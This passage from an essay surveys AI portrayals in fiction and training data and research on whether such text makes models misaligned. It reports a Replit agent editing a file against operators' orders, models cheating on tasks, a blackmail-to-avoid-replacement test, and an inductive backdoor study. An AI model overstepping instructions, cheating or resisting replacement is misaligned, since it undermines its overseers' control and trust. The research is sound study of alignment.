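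Word counts are a poor measure of hostility. They make machines in print look far nicer than machines on film, but Beentjes checked samples by hand and reports that the software did badly. In one novel, it mistook a remark about a prince's age for a sentence about AI. A list of "helpful" words picked up four sentences in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", including a plea to help a man get down and a statement that the computer AM's punishments would never "serve" to reduce its hatred. The book with the highest share of "doom" words, *The Ascension Factor*, is set on a planet called Pandora, and "Pandora" was on the doom list. An emotion-detection program classed the start of the Easter holidays as fear.

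Even where the software worked, the difference between positive and negative language could be small. In *I, Robot*, 5.9 percent of the words in the selected sentences were positive and 5.0 percent negative. In 27 books, the language was less positive at the end than at the beginning, but many novels get grimmer as they approach a climax. Learning anything about AI from these figures would require running the same program on similar novels without machines. The sample is also lopsided, since five authors or writing teams account for 18 of the 39 books, and Banks alone wrote six.

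Two books share the highest score for helpful words, Banks's *Excession*, with its willing Minds, and *The Humanoid Touch*, Jack Williamson's later novel about his smothering humanoids. Even software that counted "help" and "serve" perfectly would not distinguish the partners from the jailers.

### Experts' choices, and the question of Japan

In Osawa and colleagues' study, two experts rated each of the 115 fictional AIs for friendliness in five steps, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 the friendliest. Machines that resemble people averaged 0.84. AIs that run networks and buildings averaged 0.82, even though that group includes Skynet. "Buddy" machines, the group that includes HAL, averaged 0.56, and simple automatic machines averaged 0.58. Scores varied so much within each group that the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Weighting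 each average by the size of its group gives about 0.73 for the whole collection, towards the friendly end of the scale.

This does not mean that the typical fictional machine is friendly. The experts looked for variety, and when several AIs were alike they kept only the original. If writers copy menacing machines more often than kind ones, this rule makes fiction look friendlier than it is. The sample also covers little cinema, because 93 of the 115 AIs first appeared in novels and only seven in films.

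The two experts scored consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, which is high. Kappa measures how often two coders agree after allowing for the agreement expected by chance. It is the actual agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by one minus the expected agreement. If two people each call half of all machines hostile at random, they will agree 50 percent of the time. To reach a kappa of 0.86, they would have to agree on 93 percent of the machines, since (0.93 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.86. Stat Significant, Noessel and Boyd give no such figure for their counts. A high kappa shows only that two people used a scale in the same way, so it cannot show that friendliness was the right thing to score.

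This collection could have been used to test the claim that Japanese stories are kinder to robots, because 55 of the works first appeared in Japan and 52 in the United States. However, Osawa and colleagues published average friendliness by type of machine, not by country. Peiro and colleagues recorded each film's nationality, but their shares of vocabulary would not answer the question. None of the counts described here gives a separate hostile share for each country, so the claim remains untested.

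Filling that gap with figures from English-language sources would be risky. Film databases and online summaries best cover the films their contributors have watched, and American films are shown more widely abroad than others. According to industry figures that Peiro and colleagues cite, American productions had 69 percent of the European market. Cinemas in China and India sold the most tickets in 2019, about 1.7 billion and 1.6 billion, but films made in those countries are mostly shown there. A sample drawn from English-language summaries could easily miss most of what those audiences saw.

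The three Japanese novels on the experts' list suggest that stories poorly described by a friend-or-foe label might also be missing. In Chohei Kanbayashi's *Yukikaze*, a pilot gradually learns to accept the decisions of an AI fighter aircraft that thinks nothing like a human. Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net*, from 1970, is about an AI spread through a building's telephone network. In Satoshi Hase's *Beatless*, an AI that predicts what people will do influences them through an attractive humanlike body.

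### The results side by side

| Count | Sample | What was counted | Coder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stat Significant | Over 24,000 film summaries | Films with an AI character | Trained model | About half have a villain, steady for 70 years |
| Sci-fi Interfaces | Screen science fiction to 2017 | Films and series | One person | Slightly negative, higher than in the 1920s |
| Boyd | 157 films | Endings | One author | 20 full doom, 81 threat averted, 56 no doom |
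| Peiro and colleagues | 113 film synopses | Passages of text | Software, with names added by researchers | 27% "antagonist", 22% "support" |
| Osawa and colleagues | 115 AIs, mostly from novels | Individual machines | Two experts | Friendliness about 0.73 out of 1 |
| Beentjes | 39 books, 1950–2015 | Words | Software | More positive than negative words in 34 books |

Four sources classify HAL, the computer in *2001*, or his film differently. Stat Significant groups him with the iconic rogue computers, and Boyd lists *2001* under threats averted. The Japanese experts' data place him among the buddies, while Alceste puts the film in the "institution" group with *Colossus* and *WarGames*. Each label is defensible, and they don't contradict each other because they describe different aspects of the character or film.

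Stat Significant's figure of one half is the most useful of these for judging how often AI is the villain in a film, because its sample is by far the largest and nobody picked the films for their machines. Its weakness is the unknown error rate, and a modest check would help a lot. Two people could each read 200 of the summaries that the model flagged, without seeing its labels, and compare their answers with each other's and with the model's. They should allow "mixed" as an answer, because *Terminator 2* would otherwise still be misclassified.

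### What the counts leave out about motive

None of these researchers measured rebellion, servility, cooperation or tragedy directly. The counts of villains and threats come closest to measuring rebellion, but they also include machines that do harm while following orders, such as the computer in *WarGames*. Friendliness scores and lists of helpful words don't separate servility from cooperation.

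The counts include no figure for tragedy. Boyd discusses artificial people who want their freedom as one of five recurring types, and remarks that their revolt can look more like abolition than like Skynet's war, but gives no total for them. The table of endings lists *Blade Runner* in the same row as *WALL-E*, as a film without doom, although the replicants die young because a company designed them to.

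Coding for motive would take longer than coding for villains, but ordinary methods would be enough. For each machine, a coder could record whose goal it pursues, whether it is able to refuse, and whether the story presents it as wronged. A machine could have more than one label, as Roy Batty should. The results might differ considerably from the villain counts. Stat Significant found villains in about half of films with AI characters. If a third of those villains were only carrying out orders, as the autopilot in *WALL-E* is, rebels would appear in about a third of the films.

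## Which machine stories end up in training data

Stat Significant counted each film once, regardless of how many people saw it. A training corpus mentions a famous film many times, in plot summaries, reviews, fan wikis, fan fiction, jokes and comparisons in the news, but may contain only a cast list for an obscure one. Such a corpus also lacks the full text of many books.

Fame can greatly change the mix of machine stories in training data. Suppose that in a hypothetical set of 100 works about machines, 50 have a hostile machine, and people discuss each of those five times as often as each of the others. If the other 50 works get one mention each, the hostile works get 250 of the 300 mentions, or 83 percent. If people discussed the hostile works only twice as often, their share of mentions would be 67 percent, and if people discussed the other works five times as often as the hostile ones,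 it would be 17 percent.

No published study gives the ratio of hostile to friendly machines in training data, and hostile ones may not be the majority. The Terminator is famous, but so are R2-D2 and WALL-E. Training data probably contains little more about an obscure pulp story such as Gelula's "Automaton" than a few encyclopedia entries.

A mention of a hostile machine may also have nothing to do with its hostility. Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues (2019), in *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, searched the Association for Computing Machinery's library of computer science publications for 18 popular screen robots. They found 121 relevant mentions in 102 publications from 1973 to 2017, most of them neutral or utopian. Papers increasingly mentioned a robot for its voice or way of talking. If 100 of the 250 mentions of hostile works in the invented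 example were neutral, only 150 of the 300 total mentions, or half, would present a hostile machine. This equals the share of works that are hostile, so the effect of fame would disappear. However, computer scientists are not typical writers, and 121 mentions is a small sample.

Retelling can also change a machine's motive. A joke about HAL usually keeps his refusal to open the pod bay doors and leaves out the secret orders that cause his breakdown in Clarke's novel. A fan wiki article may explain those orders in detail. A model trained only on the jokes would learn that HAL rebelled, but not that he had been given impossible instructions.

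### What the web archives collect

Most developers of language models rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts its size at more than 300 billion pages, with another three to five billion added each month. In December 2025 its most frequent sites included Wikipedia, the blogging service Blogspot and Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis about films, games and television series. They also included eBay and the European Union's website, so the archive contains plenty of material other than stories.

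Common Crawl is not a representative sample of the web. The Mozilla Foundation explains that Common Crawl's largely automated crawler gives priority to sites that other sites often link to. It does not collect pages that require a login, which excludes much of social media. Sites with paywalls are probably underrepresented too, according to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* A free fan wiki about *The Matrix* therefore has a better chance of entering the archive than a subscribers-only review or a private discussion group.

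Developers usually filter the archive before training, removing duplicate pages and unwanted material such as pornography and forums full of hate speech. Removing duplicates only partly reduces the advantage of famous stories, because it deletes identical copies of a page but would leave a hundred differently worded summaries of *The Terminator*.

### Books in older models

BookCorpus, the best-documented early collection of books, consisted of free books from Smashwords, a website for self-published authors, rather than the famous robot stories. Researchers assembled it in 2014. Google used it to train BERT, an influential early language model, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) found 2,881 romances in the files, about 26 percent of the total, and 1,502 fantasy books. The researchers who built the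 collection had counted 786 works of science fiction, about 7 percent. A separate vampire category contained 600 books.

Only 7,185 of the 11,038 books were unique. Bandy and Vincent found 2,930 that appeared more than once, including six with five copies each, so a self-published robot novel could count several times because its author listed it under several genres. Motives also can't be inferred from genre counts, since a science fiction novel may have no intelligent machine and a romance may have an android.

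OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without publishing its training data, so *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) tested which books the model could recall. The researchers took passages of about 40 to 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) that contained one character's name and no other names, hid the name, and asked the model to supply it. The names were almost impossible to guess. One researcher who tried the test without looking anything up got none right, and always answering "Mary" would have been right 0.6 percent of the time.

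The test covered 571 works of fiction, with 100 passages from each. GPT-4 supplied the right name in 23.5 percent of the passages from science fiction and fantasy, compared with 2.9 percent for romance and 2.6 percent for books nominated for the Pulitzer Prize. Only the older classics had a higher rate, at 24.4 percent. Of the 20 copyrighted books on which GPT-4 scored highest, 12 were science fiction or fantasy.

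Many of these books are about wizards, dragons or dictatorships, so the result is weaker evidence about machine stories than it first appears. Among the books from earlier sections, GPT-4 scored 65 percent on *Frankenstein*, 26 percent on *Dune*, 22 percent on *Neuromancer* and 17 percent on *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* None of them is a simple story of robots rising against mankind. *Frankenstein* is about an abandoned creature, and the thinking machines in *Dune* are gone before the novel begins. If text about killer robots dominated GPT-4's training data, it probably came more from films and writing about those films than from these novels.

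Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to recall a book better when passages from it appeared more often online. For books published before 1928, which are out of copyright in the United States, the rank correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of Google results for short passages from the book was 0.74, where 1 means that the two orders match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. For later books it was only 0.37. Many of the copyrighted passages appeared on the reader-review site Goodreads or in study aids such as LitCharts and Quizlet. A teacher who assigns a novel can therefore increase its presence in training data, because students and publishers then produce notes, quizzes and summaries.

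When GPT-4 got a name wrong, the name it gave was more likely to come from a book it had memorised than from one it had not. Chang and colleagues conclude that information from memorised books leaks into other stories. Popular machine characters could presumably carry over in the same way, although the experiment tested only names.

Training data also includes film scripts. Beguš (2023), in *Experimental narratives*, used a similar test on works about artificial humans and concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised every film or series script tried, including *Metropolis*, *2001*, *The Terminator*, *Her* and *Ex Machina*. Fans quote some of these films so often that a model could pass parts of the test without being trained on a whole script. In either case, the training data contained dialogue and not just summaries.

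### What the court records add

Lawsuits by authors have since revealed more about the books that companies collected. *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (Elkins, 2026) describes documents from one of these suits, *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta trained its Llama models on collections that included Books3, a large set of pirated books, and on material from LibGen, an online library of pirated works. Employees called the plan to use LibGen a "medium-high legal risk", and in one internal exchange, someone described books as "actually more important than web data" for training.

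About two-thirds of Books3 is nonfiction, which leaves roughly 60,000 works of fiction, more than eight times the number of unique books in BookCorpus. Books3 includes novels by Nobel Prize winners, self-published erotica, and novels based on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Elkins infers that literary merit did not guide the selection. The court records do not establish which kinds of book improved the models, or whether fiction improved them more than other books did.

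Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a similar case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The settlement covers nearly half a million works, and a court had not given it final approval as of July 2026. The case was about the company's acquisition and storage of pirated copies, so the settlement does not prove that every one of those works went into a model. Even if they all did, they would number far fewer than the 23.6 million books that the Library of Congress had catalogued by 2013, according to Bandy and Vincent.

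Developers also choose how heavily to draw on each collection. In 2020 OpenAI assigned 8 percent of the training mix for GPT-3 to each of two book collections whose contents it never disclosed. Even a complete list of titles would not show the mix of stories a model trained on, because a developer can use one collection several times and only part of another.

Training data can include a story's plot without including the book. A model could learn the plot of "With Folded Hands" from an encyclopedia entry without seeing any of Williamson's prose. It would get an outline of what the humanoids do, but little of the dread Underhill feels as they do it.

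### What researchers have measured in open corpora

Anyone can search the text of an open corpus. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) searched two of them for phrases such as "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded". She found 138 in the Pile, a corpus from before chatbot transcripts became widespread, and 1,415 in the newer and much larger Dolma, which is fewer than one per billion tokens in each. The search would miss any sentence that calls a machine by its name, such as "HAL refused", so these low counts don't show that stories about machines are rare.

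Šekrst also searched the texts that developers use in post-training. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the Pile, but it appears about 2,664 times per billion tokens in one collection of example conversations. Šekrst concludes that pretraining text describes machines that speak, while post-training text is written in a machine's voice. The helpful assistant in those conversations is also a portrayal of AI, but a developer selected it deliberately, unlike the Terminator jokes on the web.

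Corpora collected since 2022 also contain many accounts of what real chatbots do. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) asserts that the real examples in pretraining text "overwhelmingly show aligned chatbots", meaning chatbots that behave as their developers intend. The claim is plausible, since most chatbot conversations are about recipes, homework or code, but the paper gives no count. People also have more reason to write about a chatbot that threatens someone than one that fixes a spreadsheet, so even nonfiction may overrepresent misbehaviour.

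*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a survey of stories in a training corpus. It describes the narrative make-up of such corpora as "largely unexplored". The researchers trained a program to score short passages on features such as conflict, emotion and sense of place, and applied it to about 13 million passages from the training corpus Dolma. Passages from the discussion site Reddit and from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, scored high on conflict and on following events through one character's eyes. Wikipedia scored low on both. The same film might therefore appear as a dry summary on Wikipedia and a much more vivid retelling on Reddit.

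Conflict in this study includes struggles with institutions, the physical world and oneself, so a divorce and a robot war could get the same score. Johnson and colleagues did not record whether a character was a machine. They also deliberately included more narrative passages than a random sample would, so their figures do not measure how common stories are in Dolma as a whole.

No published count appears to sort the machines in Common Crawl, Dolma or any comparable corpus by motive, or even into friends and villains. A keyword blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) flagged 9.30 percent of one pretraining corpus, but its most common triggers were technical terms such as "machine learning", so the figure does not measure fiction. The claim that training data is full of hostile machines is a reasonable guess about famous films, but no measurement supports it as a claim about proportions.

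Researchers could start by having people label a few thousand random passages that mention a robot, an AI or a well-known machine character. The labelers would need a category for passages that give the machine no motive, because many would be advertisements for vacuum cleaners or instructions for installing software.

### Stories that models write themselves

Without a census of the machine stories in training data, some researchers have studied the stories that models generate. Beguš compared 250 stories that paid online workers in the United States wrote in June 2019 with 80 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated in March 2023. The workers and models continued the same openings, in which a human creates an artificial human and then the creator or another person falls in love with it. The plot goes back to the Greek myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor who falls in love with his statue.

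The models' stories were "overwhelmingly techno-positive". A brilliant scientist builds a perfect companion, society learns to accept the couple, and the story ends with the lesson that love knows no boundaries. The human stories were more varied, and only they dealt with loneliness, obsession, or violence by or against artificial people. One included a war with robots.

The opening called for a love story, so these results do not mean that GPT-4's training data was full of happy androids. It also steered people towards particular films. The workers who named an influence most often chose *Her*, *Ex Machina* or *Frankenstein*, and rarely mentioned *The Terminator*. The models did have darker material to draw on, since Beguš found that they had memorised the scripts of *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*.

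Post-training may explain part of the difference. Elkins hypothesises that safety training and the use of human preferences discourage models from writing about conflict. Models' stories about subjects other than AI are also mild. Elkins cites a study by Rettberg and Wigers in which one model wrote 11,800 stories, nearly all with the same plot: somebody in a small town resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. People have written a great deal of fiction about murder, so these stories do not reproduce the mix found in human fiction.

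The form of a request also affects what a model writes. Šekrst asked a small open model that had been through post-training to write its own diary, and it described an ordinary human day. When Šekrst asked instead for the diary of a fictional AI, 12 of 25 entries contained something recognisably AI-like. People write nearly all diaries, so the word "diary" may have influenced the model more than anything it had learned about machines.

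Another collection, *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026), contains 4,536 texts, including some refusals, from 12 models. The models were asked to write long fairy tales about two animals, such as an octopus and a hedgehog, with a hidden meaning. The meaning might be the coexistence of humans and AI, the ideal relationship between two AIs, or the model's own situation. Each model wrote as its default character and as two versions of Sydney, the character that told Kevin Roose it wanted to be alive.

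Milička and Bednářová did not count motives. They list as open questions whether the AI characters are equal or subordinate to the humans, and whether the two come into conflict. A bedtime story for a child is also likely to end well, whatever the training data contains. They did notice that an octopus in a story tended to stand for the AI.

The fables are better evidence of how a machine character gets into training data. Microsoft changed its chatbot within weeks of Sydney's appearance, but by then transcripts, news articles and blog posts about Sydney were all over the web, and later models trained on them. In one version of the experiment, the models' only instruction was "You are Sydney". Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released more than two years after the original Sydney disappeared, responded with a fable full of short, nearly identical sentences, such as "I'm confused. I'm afraid." Milička and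 Bednářová recognise this repetition as typical of the original Sydney, and attribute it in that model partly to a badly chosen technical setting that the newer models do not share.

Sydney shows that a machine can become a character in training data without a novelist or a film studio. But it is a single, famous case, so we can't tell from it how much weight such characters have in a whole corpus. Milička and Bednářová have published their fables online under a licence that allows reuse, so later models may train on those too.

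## Whether reading about hostile AI makes a model behave worse

Researchers have trained models on different amounts of text about hostile machines and compared the results, although nobody has counted the hostile machines in training data. They were testing a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment, the idea that models behave badly partly because their training text describes AI behaving badly. Misalignment is AI behaviour that goes against what the system's developers and users intend, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

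### The steps of the argument

A model learns from its training text how AI systems tend to behave. This can cause misalignment only if three other conditions hold. First, the text must include many AI systems that deceive people, seek power or refuse to be switched off. Second, the model must play such a character once its developers tell it that it is an AI. If the model can send emails or run programs, playing the character means taking real actions. Third, post-training must leave some of this tendency in place.

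The idea that language models play characters goes back to a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) build on it and explain why pretraining would teach a model to do this. A speaker's traits, values and style stay fairly constant, so a model that infers who is speaking can better predict the next words. On this view, pretraining produces a model that can imitate many characters, and post-training blends some of them into the assistant.

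In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applied the idea to writing about dangerous AI in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). Turner wanted companies to test the effect and, if it was real, change how they train models. He did not ask people to stop writing about the risks.

Three months later, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in *the void* (2025) that developers had asked models to play an AI assistant without saying much about who that assistant was. According to one reader's summary, the models filled in the character partly from what people say about language models. *Signifier flotation devices* (2025), a post on the blog davidyat.es, describes the assistant as a science fiction robot and compares chatting with it to co-authoring a novel. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with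 most of nostalgebraist's essay but doubted that discussing future misalignment has a substantial effect.

Some small results support individual steps of the hypothesis. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model trained on statements that the company Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When the model was told in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, it acted on that description and answered in German.

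*Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to have the goals of the friendly Terminator in the later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the year of the first film, the model adopted hostile goals, although that year never appeared in the fine-tuning examples. It apparently filled in the rest of the role from what it had learned about the films. But the researchers had trained it to act as the Terminator, which chatbot developers would not do.

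Turner's post cites an attempt to trace a model's answer back to its training text. The model had said it would prefer to keep running. The document that most influenced this answer was a script featuring HAL 9000, and the next was a story in which a man dying of thirst encounters a snake. Models can therefore learn about wanting to survive from stories about people, so the idea would remain in the training text even if HAL were removed.

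Transformer also reports that during training, Claude 4, a commercial model, sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's experiments, probably because the company had published transcripts of the experiment. Anthropic had to take extra measures to stop the behavior.

Turner told the publication Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical". Models do misbehave in ways that people had predicted online, but Turner acknowledged that those predictions may simply have been right, or that researchers may find only what they look for. A science fiction writer who commented on the article argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, so fictional and real machines could both resist shutdown without one copying the other. Deciding between these explanations requires comparing models that differ only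 in their training text.

### Four models with different reading

Cameron Tice and five colleagues published the first controlled test, *Alignment Pretraining*, in January 2026. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on roughly 550 billion tokens. The models were far smaller than a leading chatbot, but each still cost about $35,000 to train.

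The first of the four models trained on ordinary web text. The second trained on the same text after a blocklist had removed most of the material about AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which other models write for use as training data and which made up about 1 percent of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that misbehave, and the other's described AI systems that behave well in similar situations. Raising the share of one kind of document in this way is called upsampling.

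The blocklist removed any document that contained the name of a hostile machine such as HAL 9000 or Skynet, the name of a company such as OpenAI, or a technical term such as "transformer". It removed other documents that mentioned a robot or an AI only if they also contained a word from several lists of warning signs. Those lists included "kills" and "evil" but also "goals", so the rule would have removed a report on a robot football match. The researchers accepted losing 9.30 percent of the pretraining data because they wanted to miss as few documents about hostile machines as possible, and they replaced the lost data by repeating documents that had passed.

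The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. Each question puts the model in the position of an AI that can behave well or choose a tempting alternative, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is designing a successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from blog posts, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety.

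The researchers generated matching synthetic documents for the 2,671 questions based on blog posts, podcasts and similar sources, nearly 3,000 of each kind per question. They generated none for the 1,503 textbook questions, which therefore test whether an effect carries over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
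|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to the textbook questions. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers misbehaving and decides against it. They give examples of how an AI might handle temptation, whereas the filtered model's training data contained very little about AI. The textbook questions were not completely new, though, since they shared a question writer and format with the other questions and covered many of the same dangers.

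The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. These examples raised the share of misaligned answers by six points, to 51 percent, on the matching questions and had no effect on the others. Choosing at random would produce misaligned answers half the time, so 51 percent does not show a preference for misbehaving.

Choosing answers by their position may also have raised the score of the model trained on ordinary text. Small models often favour whichever answer comes first. The researchers asked every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50 percent. If a model answered 40 percent of the questions by position and the rest by content, and chose the misaligned answer on 30 percent of the rest, its overall score would be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30, or 38 percent, rather than 30. The model trained on ordinary text favoured one position more than the other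 three models did.

The filtered model is the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm, because its share of misaligned answers was lower than the unfiltered model's by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the blocklist also removed a lot of text about software, biology and the military. On a separate test of traits such as psychopathy, the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one, and Tice and colleagues suspect that it had learned little about how an AI should behave and answered closer to random. They trained only one model of each kind, so they could not measure how much two identical training runs would differ by chance.

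### Results after post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and a set of better and worse answers to compare. The researchers also trained some versions that received the synthetic documents only during the last tenth of training before post-training. Other versions received them in a short extra stage at the very end, and saw about a tenth as many as the versions that had them throughout.

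This table covers the questions with matching documents. For the last column, the researchers began each test with the sentence "You are an AI assistant."

| Change to the training text | Before post-training | After, with no introduction | After, told it is an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 41% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 27% | 27% |
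| Misaligned AI added in the last tenth | 67% | 45% | 47% |
| Misaligned AI added at the very end | 74% | 46% | 48% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Aligned AI added in the last tenth | 6% | 24% | 20% |
| Aligned AI added at the very end | 1% | 15% | 14% |

The model with misaligned AI added throughout and the filtered model both ended up behaving better than the model trained on ordinary text. A simple rule that more hostile AI in the training text makes a model worse cannot explain both results, because the first model's text contained more of it than the baseline's and the filtered model's contained almost none. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to steer away from it later. A commenter on the paper's forum version made a related argument against filtering, that a model trained without any text about cheating on its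 training tasks may cheat less often at first but has less to help it correct itself once it does.

Documents about misaligned AI left a model worse than the baseline only when they were added late in training. The models trained this way are the study's clearest evidence that such text can do lasting harm. Before post-training, they chose the misaligned answer well over half the time, which guessing cannot explain. But films and novels are scattered through the whole corpus rather than concentrated at the end of training, which is closer to how the model that improved was trained.

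Telling the unfiltered model that it was an AI assistant raised its share of misaligned answers from 35 to 41 percent, and from 29 to 39 percent on the textbook questions. The filtered model's share rose by about one point on each set of questions. This partly fits the hypothesis, since a model trained on a lot of text about AI would produce this pattern if it behaved like the AI described there. However, the introduction made almost no difference to the models trained on the most text about misaligned AI. It also improved the answers of three older models from other developers, which the researchers tested for comparison.

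Minder and colleagues got a different result on timing. They inserted short comments on moral questions, written in the voice of the future assistant, into about a tenth of the documents used to train a 3-billion-parameter model. When the comments appeared from the start of training, the finished assistant gave more weight to truthfulness and justice and made safer choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Adding the comments only near the end did not have these effects, but it did make the model harder to trick into harmful answers. The two studies differ in more than timing, since Tice's documents mostly describe AI systems from outside. Neither study is enough to conclude that early or late text always matters more.

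Adding synthetic documents also made the models slightly less capable. Across seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the average score fell from 49 to 45 percent for the model with documents about aligned AI added throughout, and to 47 percent for the late versions. One of the largest drops was from 66 to 55 percent on a test of everyday physical reasoning. The model with documents about misaligned AI added throughout averaged 46 percent, so the loss probably has little to do with whether the documents showed good or bad machines.

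### Friendly fiction did not help much

*Alignment Pretraining* also tested two collections of stories, and both did much worse than the documents written around the test questions. One contained 5,219 book-length works of out-of-copyright fiction, rewritten to include a kind AI. In its *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified by a special marker instead of a name. The researchers added each collection to the last stage of pretraining for a model whose training text about AI they had already filtered.

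When the researchers told the model that it was the nameless being in the stories, the stories helped somewhat. This modestly supports the idea that models learn how particular characters behave, but the stories were still not a good substitute for the targeted documents.

Tice and colleagues offer several reasons for the failure. A novel devotes most of its words to plot, scenery and other characters, so each page contains little about AI. The stories also rarely put their machines in high-stakes situations like those in the test questions, and a small model may not be able to generalize from a loyal friend on a raft to an AI that refuses to copy itself to a secret server. The targeted documents resembled the test much more closely, which may be the main reason they did so well.

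Stories about rebellious machines may still make a model behave worse, but the study cannot determine whether they do, because the researchers did not test each type of document separately. The targeted documents included science fiction passages and film plot summaries, alongside research papers, news articles and textbook chapters. The blocklist also treated a plot summary of *The Terminator*, a news story about OpenAI and a safety researcher's essay on deceptive AI in the same way. If the text it removed was harmful, any of these types could have caused the harm.

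Neither story collection in this study had a hostile counterpart. For a fairer test of fiction, researchers could write pairs of novels with the same setting and length, one with a hostile machine and one with a helpful one. They could then train one model on the hostile versions and an otherwise identical model on the helpful versions.

### Whether post-training matters more

Critics of *AI 2027* said that publishing stories about AI disasters could help cause one. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded with *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. *We aren't worried* mainly argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude, for example, does not behave like the Terminator, and it even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which few fictional robots care about.

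The group expects post-training to become more important as companies spend more computing power on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It argues that such training could teach a model to pursue success and power even without the influence of stories. As an early sign, it cites a coding agent at the company Replit that kept trying to edit a file after its operators had told it not to.

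The AI Futures Project also discusses an experiment that seems to count against its view. Anthropic researchers trained Claude on invented documents claiming that Claude often cheats on its tasks, and the model then cheated more. But post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect. The group adds that any one story is "a drop in the ocean" of training text. The group writes such stories and so has an interest in this conclusion, but that does not make the argument wrong.

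In *Alignment Pretraining*, post-training only partly removed the differences in behavior between models with different pretraining, which suggests that it does not matter much more than pretraining. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from 14 points to 4 when the models had no introduction, but only to 10 when the researchers told them that they were AI assistants. The advantage from adding text about aligned AI throughout pretraining shrank from 36 points to 22 or 29, depending on the introduction. Further training on harmless coding and quiz questions did not remove the differences.

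One result strongly supports the objection. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which is known to make models misbehave in unrelated conversations. All four became broadly misaligned, whatever text about AI they had been trained on before.

The study's post-training was also lighter than the kind the AI Futures Project had in mind. It included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples dealt mainly with harmful requests from users, so they provided little training on deception or power-seeking, which the questions tested.

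### Larger models and more realistic tests

OpenAI repeated part of the experiment with a larger model and much heavier post-training. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice's documents about misaligned AI, one on the same number about aligned AI, and one on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training that might hide the documents' effect.

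On the original two-option questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all three usually chose the aligned answer. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. The good examples helped in a test of whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, but the model trained on bad examples did better in a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. In tasks where the models could act, such as coding problems that they could solve only by cheating, the three had similar average scores.

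OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making the model more familiar with misalignment. That would also explain why Tice's model with text about misaligned AI added throughout training improved so much in post-training. This explanation fits poorly with the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a model copies whatever the AI in the text does. OpenAI tested only one collection of documents and added it only at a late stage, so a different collection might still have a larger effect.

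A reader of the AI Futures Project's essay objected that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training did not cover. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Models first trained on different documents about their intended values ended up with different values after identical fine-tuning.

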